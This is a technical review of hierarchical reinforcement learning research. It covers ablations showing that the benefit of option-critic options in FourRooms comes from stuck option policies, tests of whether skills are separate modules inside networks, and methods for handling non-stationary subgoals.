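The option-critic reaches the goal in FourRooms faster when it has more options, a result that many researchers have reproduced and built on. This seems to show that multi-step actions help. *When Do Options Help?*, a September 2026 paper by Liu and Jing, who also studied interruption, tests whether the result supports that conclusion.

They placed the goal in the east doorway and used five versions of the grid with different kinds of random movement. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with 350 seeds per setting. For their main results they froze the trained agents, removed random exploratory moves inside options, and calculated the expected number of steps exactly.

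To remove the effect of duration, they forced every option to end after one step. In the version where each step earns a reward of −1, this made almost no difference. Agents with one, two, four and eight options took 962, 821, 377 and 117 steps with learned termination, and 963, 822, 384 and 122 with forced termination. Extra options therefore still helped when each lasted only one step.

Liu and Jing also explain why training a termination rule on return adds little. If the rule and the high-level policy use the same values, no running option is worth more than the best one available. The ideal rule then returns control to the high-level policy at every step, and the agent behaves exactly as it would under forced termination. If the high-level policy gives extra credit to less-tried options but the termination rule doesn't, the rule can block exploration.

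In their example, a good option gives a reward of 1 three times in four and otherwise nothing, while a bad option always gives 0.5. With probability 1/16, the good option gives nothing on its first two tries, so its estimated value is 0. Whenever the high-level policy then proposes the good option, the termination rule compares 0.5 with 0 and keeps the bad one. The agent never tries the good option again and loses 0.25 per step on average. Over a million steps, the expected loss is at least 15,600, while an agent that always chooses again loses at most about 890. This is a worst case, and they also give an example in which the rule avoids needless exploration.

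According to the abstract, learned termination "contributes nothing", but the paper's tables don't fully support this. When the only reward was at the goal, as in the original experiments, agents with two options took 12 to 24 per cent fewer steps with learned termination than with forced termination. With four options the difference was about 5 per cent or less, and with eight options agents took 11 to 37 per cent more steps with learned termination. Versions with neural networks showed no consistent pattern. These figures come from the last 100 training episodes, when the agents were still exploring, and the paper doesn't compare frozen agents for this reward. The results do support the narrower claim that learned termination isn't why more options help.

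### Options as lists of random moves

Liu and Jing trace the benefit to a fault in how option policies learn. An option's policy stores a preference *w* for each move and picks moves with probabilities proportional to exp(*w*/τ). With the original settings, τ is 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.25, so every advantage is in effect multiplied by 250. If all four moves start out equally likely and the first one tried has an advantage of just 0.008, its probability jumps to 71 per cent. An advantage of 0.032 takes it to 99.9 per cent, and each of the other moves then comes up about once in 3,000 visits. The option is stuck with whichever move first looked good, a problem Liu and Jing call policy necrosis.

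An option's preferred move in a cell counts as correct if it lies on a shortest path to the goal. In a difficult version of the grid, where the agent often jumps to a random cell, a single option preferred a wrong move in 59.0 per cent of cells. With eight options, each preferred a wrong move in 59.4 per cent of cells on average, so the individual options hadn't improved. But the share of cells in which every option was wrong fell from 59.0 to 3.9 per cent, and the expected number of steps fell from 960 to 221.

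The 59 per cent is almost exactly what chance would produce. Of the 103 cells outside the goal, 65 have two moves that lie on a shortest path. If the other 38 have one each, a list of moves drawn at random would be wrong in half of the 65 cells and three-quarters of the 38, or 59.2 per cent of all cells. For *K* independent random lists, the expected share of cells in which all are wrong is

$$\frac{65}{103}\left(\frac12\right)^K+\frac{38}{103}\left(\frac34\right)^K$$

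| Options | Cells where every option is wrong, as measured | Expected from random lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 15.5% | 15.6% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The match is close enough to take seriously, though it concerns averages in one version of the task. It suggests that these options contain no knowledge of the route. The high-level policy does the useful learning by finding out which option happens to provide a good move in each cell. With more options, more cells have a good move available. But even with eight options, in 42.7 per cent of all cells a good option exists and the high-level policy prefers a bad one.

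The same calculation bears on how independent the options are. Liu and Jing estimate that two, four and eight options are worth 1.92, 3.55 and 6.20 independent ones. They summarise this as "roughly K/2", but all three estimates are well above half the number of options. With reward only at the goal, the estimates are 1.82, 2.85 and 4.14, and only the last is close to half. Liu and Jing attribute the shortfall from *K* to the options learning side by side from shared data. But fully independent random lists would also fall short, at 1.92, 3.54 and 6.17, because cells with only one good move are harder for every list.

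### What one repaired option can do

If stuck options are the problem, exploration inside the options should fix it. Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes, then copied them. One copy continued as before, while the other made a random move 10 per cent of the time. They then froze both copies and tested them without the random moves. The table gives the expected steps to the goal, averaged over the five versions of the grid, with reward only at the goal.

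| Options | Continued as before | Exploration restored | Seeds that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 350 of 350 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 344 of 350 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 211 of 350 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 138 of 350 |

One repaired option did about as well as eight unrepaired ones, so in this task the extra options mostly made up for a fault that can be fixed more simply.

The result also held in two continuous versions of FourRooms, using neural networks and 50 seeds. Agents with one option averaged 977 and 970 steps. Adding random moves reduced these averages to 299 and 250, and rewarding the policy for varying its moves reduced them to 207 and 156. With this last method, performance got steadily worse as options were added, and agents with eight options averaged 260 and 221 steps.

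Exploration corrects the options less fully than the abstract suggests. Judging by the paper's figures, in the difficult version of the grid with a reward of −1 per step, a single option trained with exploration was still wrong in at least 35 per cent of cells. With eight options, each was wrong in at least 57 per cent of cells on average, almost as many as without exploration. Liu and Jing attribute this to the eight options having to share the same amount of experience.

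The high-level policy also kept exploring during the tests, picking a random option 10 per cent of the time. This has no effect on an agent with one option, but an agent with eight will often pick a bad one. The two columns of the table are comparable within a row, but the rise from 55.4 to 60.4 steps may overstate how much having more options hurts performance.

### The case for reuse

A defender of hierarchy could fairly object that these experiments test options where they have the least to offer. Options help mainly when they are reused across tasks, which a single-task test can't measure. Nachum and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and Liu and Jing keep the goal in the same place throughout.

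Bacon and colleagues moved the goal, and the option-critic recovered faster than the flat agents. But their flat actor-critic used the same temperature as the option-critic (τ = 0.001), so it may have been slow because its only policy was stuck. An agent with several stuck policies would have more moves to choose from after the change, even if none of those policies contained a subtask. The experiment needs to be repeated with a flat agent whose policy doesn't get stuck. We also need a direct test of whether options help on new tasks, but a list of random moves would be a poor candidate for reuse.

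### A protocol for ablations

Together, these studies suggest a procedure for testing whether an agent owes its success to its options.

1. Repair the flat baseline first. It should have the same replay, multi-step rewards and exploration as the hierarchical agent, and equally careful tuning. If its policy gets stuck, the experimenter should fix that before adding options.
2. Freeze both agents after training and test them from the same starting states, with enough matched seeds to detect a moderate difference.
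3. Switch off exploration at every level, including the choice of options.
4. Change one factor at a time. Forcing options to end at every step removes duration, and a random high-level policy removes the learned choice between options. Replacing the option policies with random moves shows whether they contain any knowledge.
5. Delete options from the trained agent, both singly and in groups. Training a new agent without options shows whether they help learning, but only deletion shows whether a particular agent relies on a particular option.

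None of the experiments above carried out this last step, which is the most direct form of the third test. Deleting options one at a time might wrongly suggest that none of them matters if the remaining options can replace the deleted one. With eight random lists of moves, removing one raises the share of cells without a good move only from 3.9 to 5.4 per cent, but removing four raises it to 15.6 per cent.

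## Are skills separate parts inside a neural network?

Deleting an option is easy when each option has its own table of moves, as in the small FourRooms experiments. In larger agents, one neural network often produces all the behaviour, so an experimenter has to find an option inside the network before deleting it, and there may be no separate part to find. An agent's behaviour can divide into subtasks even if its network doesn't have a separate part for each one.

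A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron outputs a number that depends on the outputs of the layer before, and training adjusts the weights, which set the strength of each connection. Suppose one layer of an agent's network has two neurons, which output (1, 1) when the agent heads for the east door and (1, −1) when it heads for the north door. The next layer can separate the two cases by computing half the sum, which is 1 for east and 0 for north. The agent's behaviour therefore divides cleanly into two options, but neither neuron belongs to only one of them. Without the second neuron, the output is (1, 0) in both cases and the agent loses the distinction. The weights leading into the neurons also serve both options, so training that improves one option can worsen the other.

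### Changing one decision and leaving the rest alone

If options were separate parts, an agent could revise one without disturbing the others. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) identifies which learning rules allow this. It illustrates the aim with a burrito kitchen, where one cook heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and a third wraps. If the meat makes customers ill, only the second cook should change anything.

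The parts in Chang and colleagues' theory are called mechanisms, and they are smaller than options. Each mechanism is the function that scores one action, such as "move left". To define independence, Chang and colleagues follow Janzing and Schölkopf in treating each mechanism as the text of a program. Two texts are algorithmically independent if knowing one doesn't help shorten the description of the other. For example, two networks are independent in this sense if their random weights were drawn separately, but not if one is a copy of the other.

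A learning agent keeps changing its own mechanisms, so Chang and colleagues require independence again after every update:

$$I\left(f_k^{\,i+1}:f_j^{\,i+1}\;\middle|\;x^{i},f^{i}\right)\overset{+}{=}0\quad\text{for all } k\neq j$$

Here $f_k^{\,i+1}$ is mechanism *k* after the update, $x^i$ is the experience the agent has just learned from, and $f^i$ is all the mechanisms before the update. *I* measures how much knowing one mechanism shortens the description of the other, and the plus sign means "up to a constant". They prove that the condition holds after every update if and only if the mechanisms start out independent and, given the experience and the old mechanisms, the feedback to each decision is independent of the feedback to the others.

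No program can find the shortest description of every text, so nobody can check the condition directly. Chang and colleagues instead check the learning rule's causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each quantity to whatever the rule computes from it. The rule fails if it computes two feedback signals from the same hidden quantity. This check needs no training, but it assumes that a shared quantity always makes the signals dependent.

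To see what the test detects, suppose the best sequence of actions in a three-step task is A, B, C. The reward is 1 at the end, with no discounting, and the agent correctly values each of these decisions at 1. The task then changes so that D has to replace C. The agent tries A, B, C again and gets no reward.

- A rule that compares every decision with the total return gives all three an error of 0 − 1 = −1. It weakens A and B, although both are still right.
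- A single-step rule compares each decision with the immediate reward plus the best value at the next state. A's error is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 and so is B's. Only C has an error of −1.

The first rule fails the test because all three signals depend on the same total. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, always fail because probabilities must sum to 1. If three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first turns out badly, a standard update lowers the preference for it in proportion to 0.5 and raises the preferences for the other two in proportion to 0.3 and 0.2, although the agent has learned nothing about them.

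Single-step value methods such as Q-learning pass the test when the decisions don't cycle. A cycle here means that two states in the sequence lead to the same next state, so both errors depend on that state's value. Chang and colleagues set cycles aside as a special case, but they are routine for an agent exploring FourRooms, which keeps returning to the same cells.

The more restrictive assumption is that each feedback signal changes only its own mechanism, which is impossible if the mechanisms share weights. DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning, computes the values of all actions with one network, so it doesn't meet this assumption even though its update rule is a single-step one. Most agents that use neural networks share weights in this way, so the theory doesn't guarantee that they are modular.

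Chang and colleagues tested an agent that does qualify, the cloned Vickrey society. Each action has its own network, which bids for the right to act. The highest bidder acts, pays the second-highest bid, and receives the reward plus the highest bid at the next step. Under these rules, each network does best by bidding its action's true value. They compared this agent with PPO and with a version of PPO that has a separate network for each action. After training, they changed the task so that one decision in the best sequence was different. With ten seeds per agent, the bidding agent adapted fastest in all nine tasks of this kind. The gap was widest in a three-step task where only the last decision changed. There, the bidding agent learned 13.9 times more efficiently than PPO, while the PPO agent with separate networks unlearned its two correct decisions and had to relearn them, much as the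 worked example predicts.

The gap of 13.9 is the largest of nine, and independent feedback may not explain all of it. The bidding agent also learns values, while PPO learns probabilities, and the comparison included no single-step value learner with shared weights. A second experiment supports a simpler explanation, that the benefit comes from using separate networks. Agents learned one task, then another that needed different actions, then returned to the first. The bidding agent relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as PPO, but so did a version of PPO with separate networks, whose feedback signals are not independent.

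A perfect score on this test would show only that single actions have independent mechanisms. Almost every route in FourRooms includes "move right", so an agent could have an independent mechanism for each of its four moves while its options remained thoroughly mixed. To separate the options, each would need its own weights and its own feedback.

### Clusters of weights

A causal graph describes how an agent learns, so checking whether a trained network has separate parts for separate skills requires a different kind of test. Around 2020, two groups of researchers developed such tests on networks that classified images or did arithmetic. None of these networks was part of a reinforcement-learning agent, but the methods apply to any network.

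Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, clustered the weights. They treated each neuron as a node and each weight's absolute size as the strength of a link. Their score is the normalised cut rather than graph modularity (Q):

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\text{link strength leaving cluster } i}{\text{total link strength at the neurons of cluster } i}$$

In the two triangles used earlier to explain Q, one link leaves each triangle and the link counts of its nodes add up to 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29. A low n-cut means the clusters are well separated. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's link strength that leads outside it.

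A trained network could score well on clusterability merely because most of its weights are near zero. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with versions whose weights were shuffled within each layer. Clusters were typically clearer than in the shuffled versions when simple networks were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, or with pruning, which removes the weakest weights. Large networks trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffles. Medium-sized image networks mostly were not, unless training combined dropout with pruning.

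*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version that this study replaced, includes experiments that help interpret the score. It divided small pruned networks into four clusters and compared each network with 320 shuffled versions. The table's third column is the score divided by four.

| Training data | Average n-cut | Link strength leaving a cluster | Networks more clusterable than every shuffle |
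|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.00 | 50% | 7 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits, with dropout | 1.84 | 46% | 10 of 10 |
| Pictures of clothing | 1.88 | 47% | 10 of 10 |
| Pictures of clothing, with dropout | 1.73 | 43% | 10 of 10 |
| Small photographs | 2.06 | 52% | 1 of 10 |
| Random images and labels, not learned | 2.09 | 52% | 0 of 10 |
| Random images and labels, memorised | 1.88 | 47% | 10 of 10 |

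In every row, at least 43 per cent of the link strength leads out of the cluster. A walker following these links would leave its cluster about every other step, more often than the walker in the two-room example with *e* = 0.4. These networks fall far short of near-decomposability by Simon's standard, and the paper calls them "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The last row is a more serious problem for finding subtasks. Random images with random labels have no parts, yet networks that memorised them were as clusterable as those that learned to recognise clothing. Clusters of weights therefore appear when a network learns something, whether or not what it learns has parts.

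Filan and colleagues also tried a task with distinct parts, in which the network had to add two digits shown side by side in an image and give the last digit of the sum. The two halves of the image need separate processing, so the network might be expected to divide. These networks were more clusterable relative to their shuffles than networks that saw the same digit class twice, but not more clusterable in absolute terms. The researchers could also raise clusterability directly by adding a penalty during training, with little loss of accuracy. Because clusterability can change so much while performance stays nearly the same, it is weak evidence about what the network's parts do.

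### Masks that isolate a function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, object that clustering finds groups of neurons without linking them to any function. Neurons may also be the wrong unit, because two computations can pass through the same neuron using different weights. Their method starts from a function and searches for the weights that perform it:

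1. They train a network on the whole task and freeze its weights.
2. They attach a switch to every weight. Each switch can keep its weight or set it to zero, but cannot rescale it.
3. They train the switches on one subtask, with a penalty for every weight kept. The weights that survive form the subtask's mask.
4. They test the masked network on the other subtasks. They also invert the mask, which deletes the surviving weights and keeps everything else.

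Csordás and colleagues distinguish specialisation, where a network uses different weights for different functions, from reuse, where it applies the same weights wherever the same function occurs. People tend to expect the two properties together.

To test for specialisation, the researchers trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs. The masks for the two operations overlapped most in the first and last layers, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. The networks had specialised to some degree, though perhaps not enough to stop training on one operation from disturbing the other.

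The reuse test required a network to add two separate pairs of numbers, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. One adder would be enough for both. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs for a feedforward network and an LSTM. The LSTM processes its input over several steps, so it could use one adder twice.

| Weights kept | Feedforward, *a* + *b* | Feedforward, *c* + *d* | LSTM, *a* + *b* | LSTM, *c* + *d* |
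|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

Guessing among the 100 possible answers would be right 1 per cent of the time. Deleting the first adder left the second almost intact, so the networks had learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reusing one adder is hard because it needs routing. The network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to one place in the same format and send each answer to the right output, but its ordinary weights transform data as they pass it on.

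The same mismatch could arise in a hierarchical agent. "Reach the east doorway" is the same subtask in two identical rooms, but a network may learn it separately for each. Wen and colleagues prove that an agent can learn faster when parts of a problem repeat, but a network that duplicates its options would lose this benefit, even if its behaviour looked modular.

Networks also needed extra weights to combine parts they had already learned. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on all kinds of command from SCAN, a dataset in which commands such as "jump twice" are translated into moves. They then trained masks on a selection that included "jump" alone but never in combination. The selection contained all the rules needed for the missing commands, yet the masked networks did much worse on them. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half the weights for the "jump" move. Those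 weights evidently served particular combinations rather than a general rule for jumping.

### Options from agents that never had any

In these tests, experimenters look for functions they already have in mind. It is harder to find usable subtasks inside the network of an agent that learned using only single moves. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (Alikhasi and Lelis, 2024) does this for small policy networks by using a property of their ReLU neurons. A ReLU, a common type of neuron, outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. Holding a neuron permanently in either state turns the network into a simpler policy.

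Each neuron can thus be left alone, held off or held on. A network with *d* neurons in a single hidden layer has

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{d}{i}2^i=3^d$$

sub-policies. Alikhasi and Lelis used six neurons, which gives 729. To turn a sub-policy into an option, they run it for a fixed number of steps and allow every number up to the length of the longest training route. If that route had 20 steps, three such networks would yield 3 × 729 × 20 = 43,740 candidates.

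The algorithm chooses among the candidate options using the Levin loss, which estimates how many steps an agent would take to reproduce a known successful route by choosing at random. Suppose a route has 12 moves and the agent has three single actions. The loss is 12 × 3¹², or about 6.4 million steps. Adding an option gives the agent four choices at each decision. If the option shortens the route to four decisions, the loss falls to 12 × 4⁴ = 3,072. If it doesn't shorten the route, the loss rises to 12 × 4¹², about 201 million. The algorithm keeps adding the option that lowers the loss most and stops when none does. It evaluates each option on routes from tasks other than the one that produced it, which favours more general options.

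The policies came from three 9 by 9 grids with one wall each. The new tasks were in a 19 by 19 grid of four rooms, where the agent sees only the 5 by 5 cells in front of it. When the start and goal were in rooms that don't adjoin, only the agent with these options learned to reach the goal by the best route. In one example, its options cut the number of decisions from 39 to 10. The most informative control used the same loops and selection but left the policies whole. It did well when the start and goal shared a room but not in the hardest version, so splitting the networks helped.

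It is less clear whether Alikhasi and Lelis found options already in the network or created them through their search. A search through tens of thousands of candidates may find something useful even if the network never used it as a unit. Running the search on untrained networks would help settle this, but they didn't include that control. Weight masks raise the same problem. Modulating Masks, one of the methods they compared, solves new tasks by learning which weights to keep, so a trained mask can evidently create an ability as well as reveal one.

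The options also do badly on the first of the five tests, because each ends after a set number of steps, wherever the agent is. In a second environment, moving one cell takes a specific sequence of four actions. One learned option covered complete moves, but a shorter one covered only fragments of moves, and running it twice could move the agent up or finish a move to the left already under way. These fragments reduce the number of decisions the agent makes, but they don't match any part of the task. The evidence on stability is also incomplete, because Alikhasi and Lelis discarded the worst 20 per cent of runs for every method, leaving 24 of 30 seeds.

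### Subgoals in a model that predicts actions

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (December 2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues looked for options in larger networks, using a method that learns when each option ends. They trained autoregressive models to predict expert agents' next actions from what had happened so far. These models produce a sequence one item at a time, as a language model produces text.

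The experts visited coloured cells in a set order, either moving through a 7 by 7 grid or controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The grid had four subgoals, each a pair of colours to visit in turn, and every training task joined three of them. The model received observations and actions but no rewards or subgoal labels. The test task joined six subgoals, and none of its five transitions between subgoals occurs in any training task, so replaying a familiar sequence cannot solve it.

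Kobayashi and colleagues first used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the expert's current subgoal from the model's internal activations, the 256 numbers that one layer passes to the next. In a six-layer model, the probe's accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to about 50 per cent around the middle layers. Guessing among the four subgoals would give about 25 per cent. Perfect accuracy is not possible, because an expert's first moves towards a subgoal often fit several subgoals. The probe assigned a higher probability to the right subgoal as the expert made more moves.

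They then intervened. For each subgoal they trained a controller, a matrix *U* that changes the activations **e** at one layer while the rest of the model stays frozen:

$$\mathbf e\leftarrow\mathbf e+U\mathbf e$$

Switching on the right controllers in the right order solved the new tasks with a high success rate, in the grid and with the robot. The controllers worked best near the middle of the model. In the last layers, the probe could still read the subgoal well, but the subgoal was hard to change, presumably because the model had already turned it into a particular move.

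These controllers relied on the experimenters' labels. To do without them, Kobayashi and colleagues added a second network, the metacontroller, which produces a short code **z** for each controller and decides when to replace it:

$$\mathbf z_t=\beta_t\,\tilde{\mathbf z}_t+(1-\beta_t)\,\mathbf z_{t-1}$$

Here **z̃** is a newly proposed code and β is a gate between 0 and 1. At β = 0 the old code continues, and at β = 1 the new one replaces it. During training, the metacontroller receives the whole recorded sequence, including future steps, and learns to make the frozen model's predictions more accurate. Training also penalizes every proposal that carries information. A proposal has no effect while the gate is shut and needs no information then, so the best trade-off is to make informative proposals only when the expert's intention changes.

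The gate learned to switch almost completely on or off, and it opened when the expert moved on to the next subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues describe this match as essentially perfect. The result has the form of an option, in which a code sets a policy and the gate acts as its termination rule.

### Learning with the recovered options

In the final experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a new policy to choose the codes without seeing the future. After each choice, the frozen model acted under that code until the gate opened again. They call this method internal RL. The policy received a reward only at the end of a fully correct sequence, which the pretrained model alone would produce about once in a million attempts.

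Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments, over 30 runs that used ten pretrained models with three metacontrollers each. For the robot, the reported rate is relative to the experts, who completed the test task only 70 per cent of the time. All the comparison methods failed to learn within a million episodes:

- GRPO, a standard way of fine-tuning language models by reinforcement, adjusted the pretrained model's single actions. It almost never met a reward to learn from.
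- One version forced the gate open at every step, both when training the metacontroller and afterwards. It succeeded fairly often at first but didn't improve.
- Another version trained the metacontroller and the model together instead of freezing the model. It usually switched once at the start and never again, a form of option collapse.
- CompILE, an earlier method, also learns subtasks from unlabelled recordings.

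The forced-gate result is the opposite of what Liu and Jing found in FourRooms, where ending every option after one step made little difference. This is probably because the tasks differ. Liu and Jing's agents had to learn one route to a fixed goal. Here the agent gets one reward for completing six subgoals in a row, and assigning credit among a few codes is much easier than assigning it among dozens of single-step choices. How long an option lasts can matter a great deal when rewards are rare and the options are already good.

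The experiment favours hierarchy in two ways, which Kobayashi and colleagues partly acknowledge. They built the tasks from subgoals, so the recordings already contained the structure that the metacontroller recovered. They also chose a training objective that favours codes that don't depend on earlier ones, and note that this suits such tasks. It is still unclear whether the method would find sensible boundaries in recordings of behaviour that nobody designed in pieces.

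### Reading, steering and deleting

A successful probe shows that information about a subgoal is present in the activations and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might recover the number of steps since the start just as easily, even if that number has no effect on the agent's moves.

An intervention is stronger evidence because it changes behaviour. Kobayashi and colleagues tested individual codes by recording the one that was active when the robot visited a colour, then inserting it partway through a new attempt in a different layout. This raised the rate of reaching that colour from 23 to 36 per cent. For a pair of colours that the robot had never visited in that order, inserting the second colour's code raised the rate from 10 to 24 per cent. The codes therefore have a causal effect that carries over to new situations. Most attempts still failed, so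 a single code is far from a dependable option, though some of the weakness may come from noise in how the researchers collected the codes.

Successful steering also doesn't show how much of the behaviour comes from the controller. For the robot, each labelled controller is a full 256 by 256 matrix with 65,536 adjustable numbers, which might be enough to add a behaviour that the model lacked. However, controllers generalised better when the model had trained for longer, and the metacontroller failed when the model was not frozen, which suggests that the model supplies much of the behaviour. Kobayashi and colleagues also cite two recent studies that found planning subroutines lasting several steps inside the networks of agents that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by reinforcement learning alone. Networks can therefore develop such structure without imitating experts who already have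 subgoals.

Neither probing nor steering shows that the subgoals occupy separate parts of the network. All four subgoals pass through the same 256 numbers and the same later layers, as the two doors did in the two-neuron example. To test whether the parts are separate, an experimenter would have to delete whatever serves one subgoal and measure performance on all four, as Csordás and colleagues did with their two adders. If the parts are separate, each deletion should ruin performance on one subgoal and leave the other three unaffected.

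Some overlap between the weights for different subgoals would be acceptable in such a test. Every subgoal requires the robot to walk, so deleting the weights for walking should ruin all of them, and sharing those weights is the reuse that the double-addition networks lacked. Csordás and colleagues point out that for many tasks nobody knows how much sharing is desirable. A fair test would therefore also need a mask for walking, so that the experimenter could remove only the weights that distinguish one destination from another.

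## Do learned subtasks stay the same during training and across runs?

A deletion test gives a result for one trained network. The same agent may have had different subtasks a million steps earlier, and an agent trained from another seed may also have different ones. The fourth test covers both possibilities. Researchers have worked mostly on changes during training, because these make learning harder.

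Suppose an agent can choose between an option for the east door and one for the north door, and the north option succeeds 60 per cent of the time throughout training. Early in training, the east option succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts. Later, after its policy has improved, it succeeds in 90 of 100. An agent that replays all 200 attempts estimates the east option's success rate at 55 per cent, so its high-level policy keeps choosing the north door. The environment is the same, but the result of choosing the east option has changed, which researchers call non-stationarity. The agent could discard its old data, but it would then have to collect new data every time the lower level changed.

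### HIRO's relabelled goals

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, designed HIRO to keep using old data. HIRO is the agent from the earlier ablations whose high-level policy sets target positions. Each goal is a desired change in position, such as "two metres forward". Before HIRO learns from an old high-level choice, it relabels the goal as follows:

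1. It takes a stored stretch of moves with the original goal and the total reward.
2. It lists ten candidate goals. These are the original goal, the change in position that the robot actually achieved, and eight random goals close to that change.
3. For each candidate, it works out what the current lower-level policy μ would have done in the recorded states, and adds up the squared differences from the recorded moves:

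$$\sum_i \lVert a_i-\mu(s_i,\tilde g_i)\rVert^2$$

4. It stores the stretch under the candidate with the smallest sum.

Here $a_i$ is the recorded move in state $s_i$, and $\tilde g_i$ is the candidate goal, adjusted at each step so that the destination stays fixed. If an untrained robot moved one metre when its goal was to move two, and the current policy follows goals accurately, the best label for the recorded goal is probably "one metre". The relabelled record then matches what the current policy does when given that goal.

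In tests with ten seeds, HIRO often did quite well even without relabelling, but relabelling helped significantly in the two harder tasks, AntPush and AntFall. In AntFall, the robot must push a block into a chasm to get across.

Nachum and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy. They trained the lower level for two million steps and then froze it, which removes the non-stationarity. This worked better than HIRO in a task where the robot gathers apples and avoids bombs, but worse in the harder navigation tasks. Those tasks need different movements at different stages, so a stable lower level can still be unsuited to them.

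### HAC's hindsight actions

In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) instead train each level of their agent, HAC, as if the level below it were already perfect. Suppose the high-level policy sends a robot to position A, but after five moves the robot has only reached B. HAC stores the attempt as though the high-level policy had sent it to B. This record stays correct however the lower level changes, because a perfect lower level would have reached B if sent there.

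The high-level policy's reward cannot depend on the route the robot took to B, because a perfect lower level might have taken another. HAC therefore gives the policy −1 for each choice until the robot reaches the final goal, and 0 when it gets there. The stored records also cover only places the robot has reached, so the high-level policy could come to prefer distant subgoals that the records don't cover. To prevent this, HAC tests some subgoals by having the lower level pursue them without random exploration. If the lower level doesn't reach one within five moves, the high-level policy receives −5.

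HAC agents with three levels outperformed those with two in every task, and both outperformed flat agents. HAC also beat HIRO in three simulated robot tasks. But HAC replays its experience with substitute final goals, which HIRO does not, so the comparison doesn't show which agent handles non-stationarity better. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the relabelling rules themselves in a U-shaped maze. Over five runs, both rules sped up learning, and HIRO's did better than HAC's.

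### What the repairs miss

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) shows that HAC's records can become misleading again when the environment moves by itself. Suppose a robot takes ten steps to reach a moving platform early in training but only five later in training. HAC stores the same start and subgoal both times, but the platform is in a different place when the robot arrives.

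Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, identify a further problem with each method. HAC's rule about rewards excludes many tasks, since two lower-level policies may reach the same place but collect different rewards, such as 1 and 10. HIRO allows such rewards, but when it changes a goal from "two metres" to "one metre", the agent learns about the one-metre goal and gets no direct correction for the two-metre goal, which the high-level policy may still be choosing.

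Their solution relies on the fact that a single move has the same consequences whatever goal the robot was pursuing. The agent can therefore use one recorded move to update the value of any goal, provided it knows how many steps remain until the next high-level choice. If *t* steps remain and the episode continues, the target is

$$Q_t(s,g,a)=\begin{cases}r+V_{t-1}(s',g') & \text{if } t>1\\ r+\gamma V_H(s',g_{\text{new}}) & \text{if } t=1\end{cases}$$

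*V* is the value of pursuing a goal with the current lower-level policy, *H* is the number of steps between high-level choices, and *g′* is the same destination measured from the new position. At *t* = 1 the high-level policy is about to pick a new goal, $g_{\text{new}}$.

With five seeds per agent, the method reached 32.8 per cent success in AntFall, against 9.6 per cent for HIRO. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 8.8 to 39.2 percentage points. In AntPush the figures were 14 and 0 per cent, but the interval for the difference includes zero. HIRO scored much higher in its original paper after the same number of steps, with 66 per cent in AntFall and 92 per cent in AntPush, although those figures are for the best policy found in each run and so aren't directly comparable. It's unclear how much of the improvement would remain against a stronger HIRO.

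*Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the two levels of Feudal Q-learning, a hierarchical method, can converge while both are learning. The proof treats the levels as coupled processes that learn at different speeds, and it covers only finite sets of states and actions.

### Subgoals whose meaning drifts

HIRO's goals are physical positions, so "two metres forward" always means the same thing. Agents that learn from images often have no such coordinates, so they learn a representation φ, which turns each state into a short list of numbers, and express subgoals in those numbers. If φ changes during training, the same numbers refer to a different state.

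Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, show this happening in a maze. Between 150,000 and 200,000 steps, the representation moved many of the same states to new points. Their agent, HESS, discourages such changes with a penalty:

$$L_s=\mathbb E\big[\lambda(s)\,\lVert\phi(s)-\phi_{\text{old}}(s)\rVert\big]$$

The weight λ is positive for the states that already fit the training objective best and zero for the rest. The agent's representation of familiar regions therefore changes little, while it can still revise its representation of new ones. But $\phi_{\text{old}}$ is the representation just before each update, so many small changes could add up to a large one.

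HESS outperformed earlier agents in tasks with rare rewards, but it also has a new exploration strategy, so these scores don't isolate the benefit of a stable representation. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning* (2024) examines drift more directly. It reports that, in a randomised version of AntFall, its representation did not change significantly from five million steps to the end of training and was more stable than that of HESS. *S3* (2026) instead addresses how subgoals are chosen, favouring those whose outcomes a coarse model can predict with confidence.

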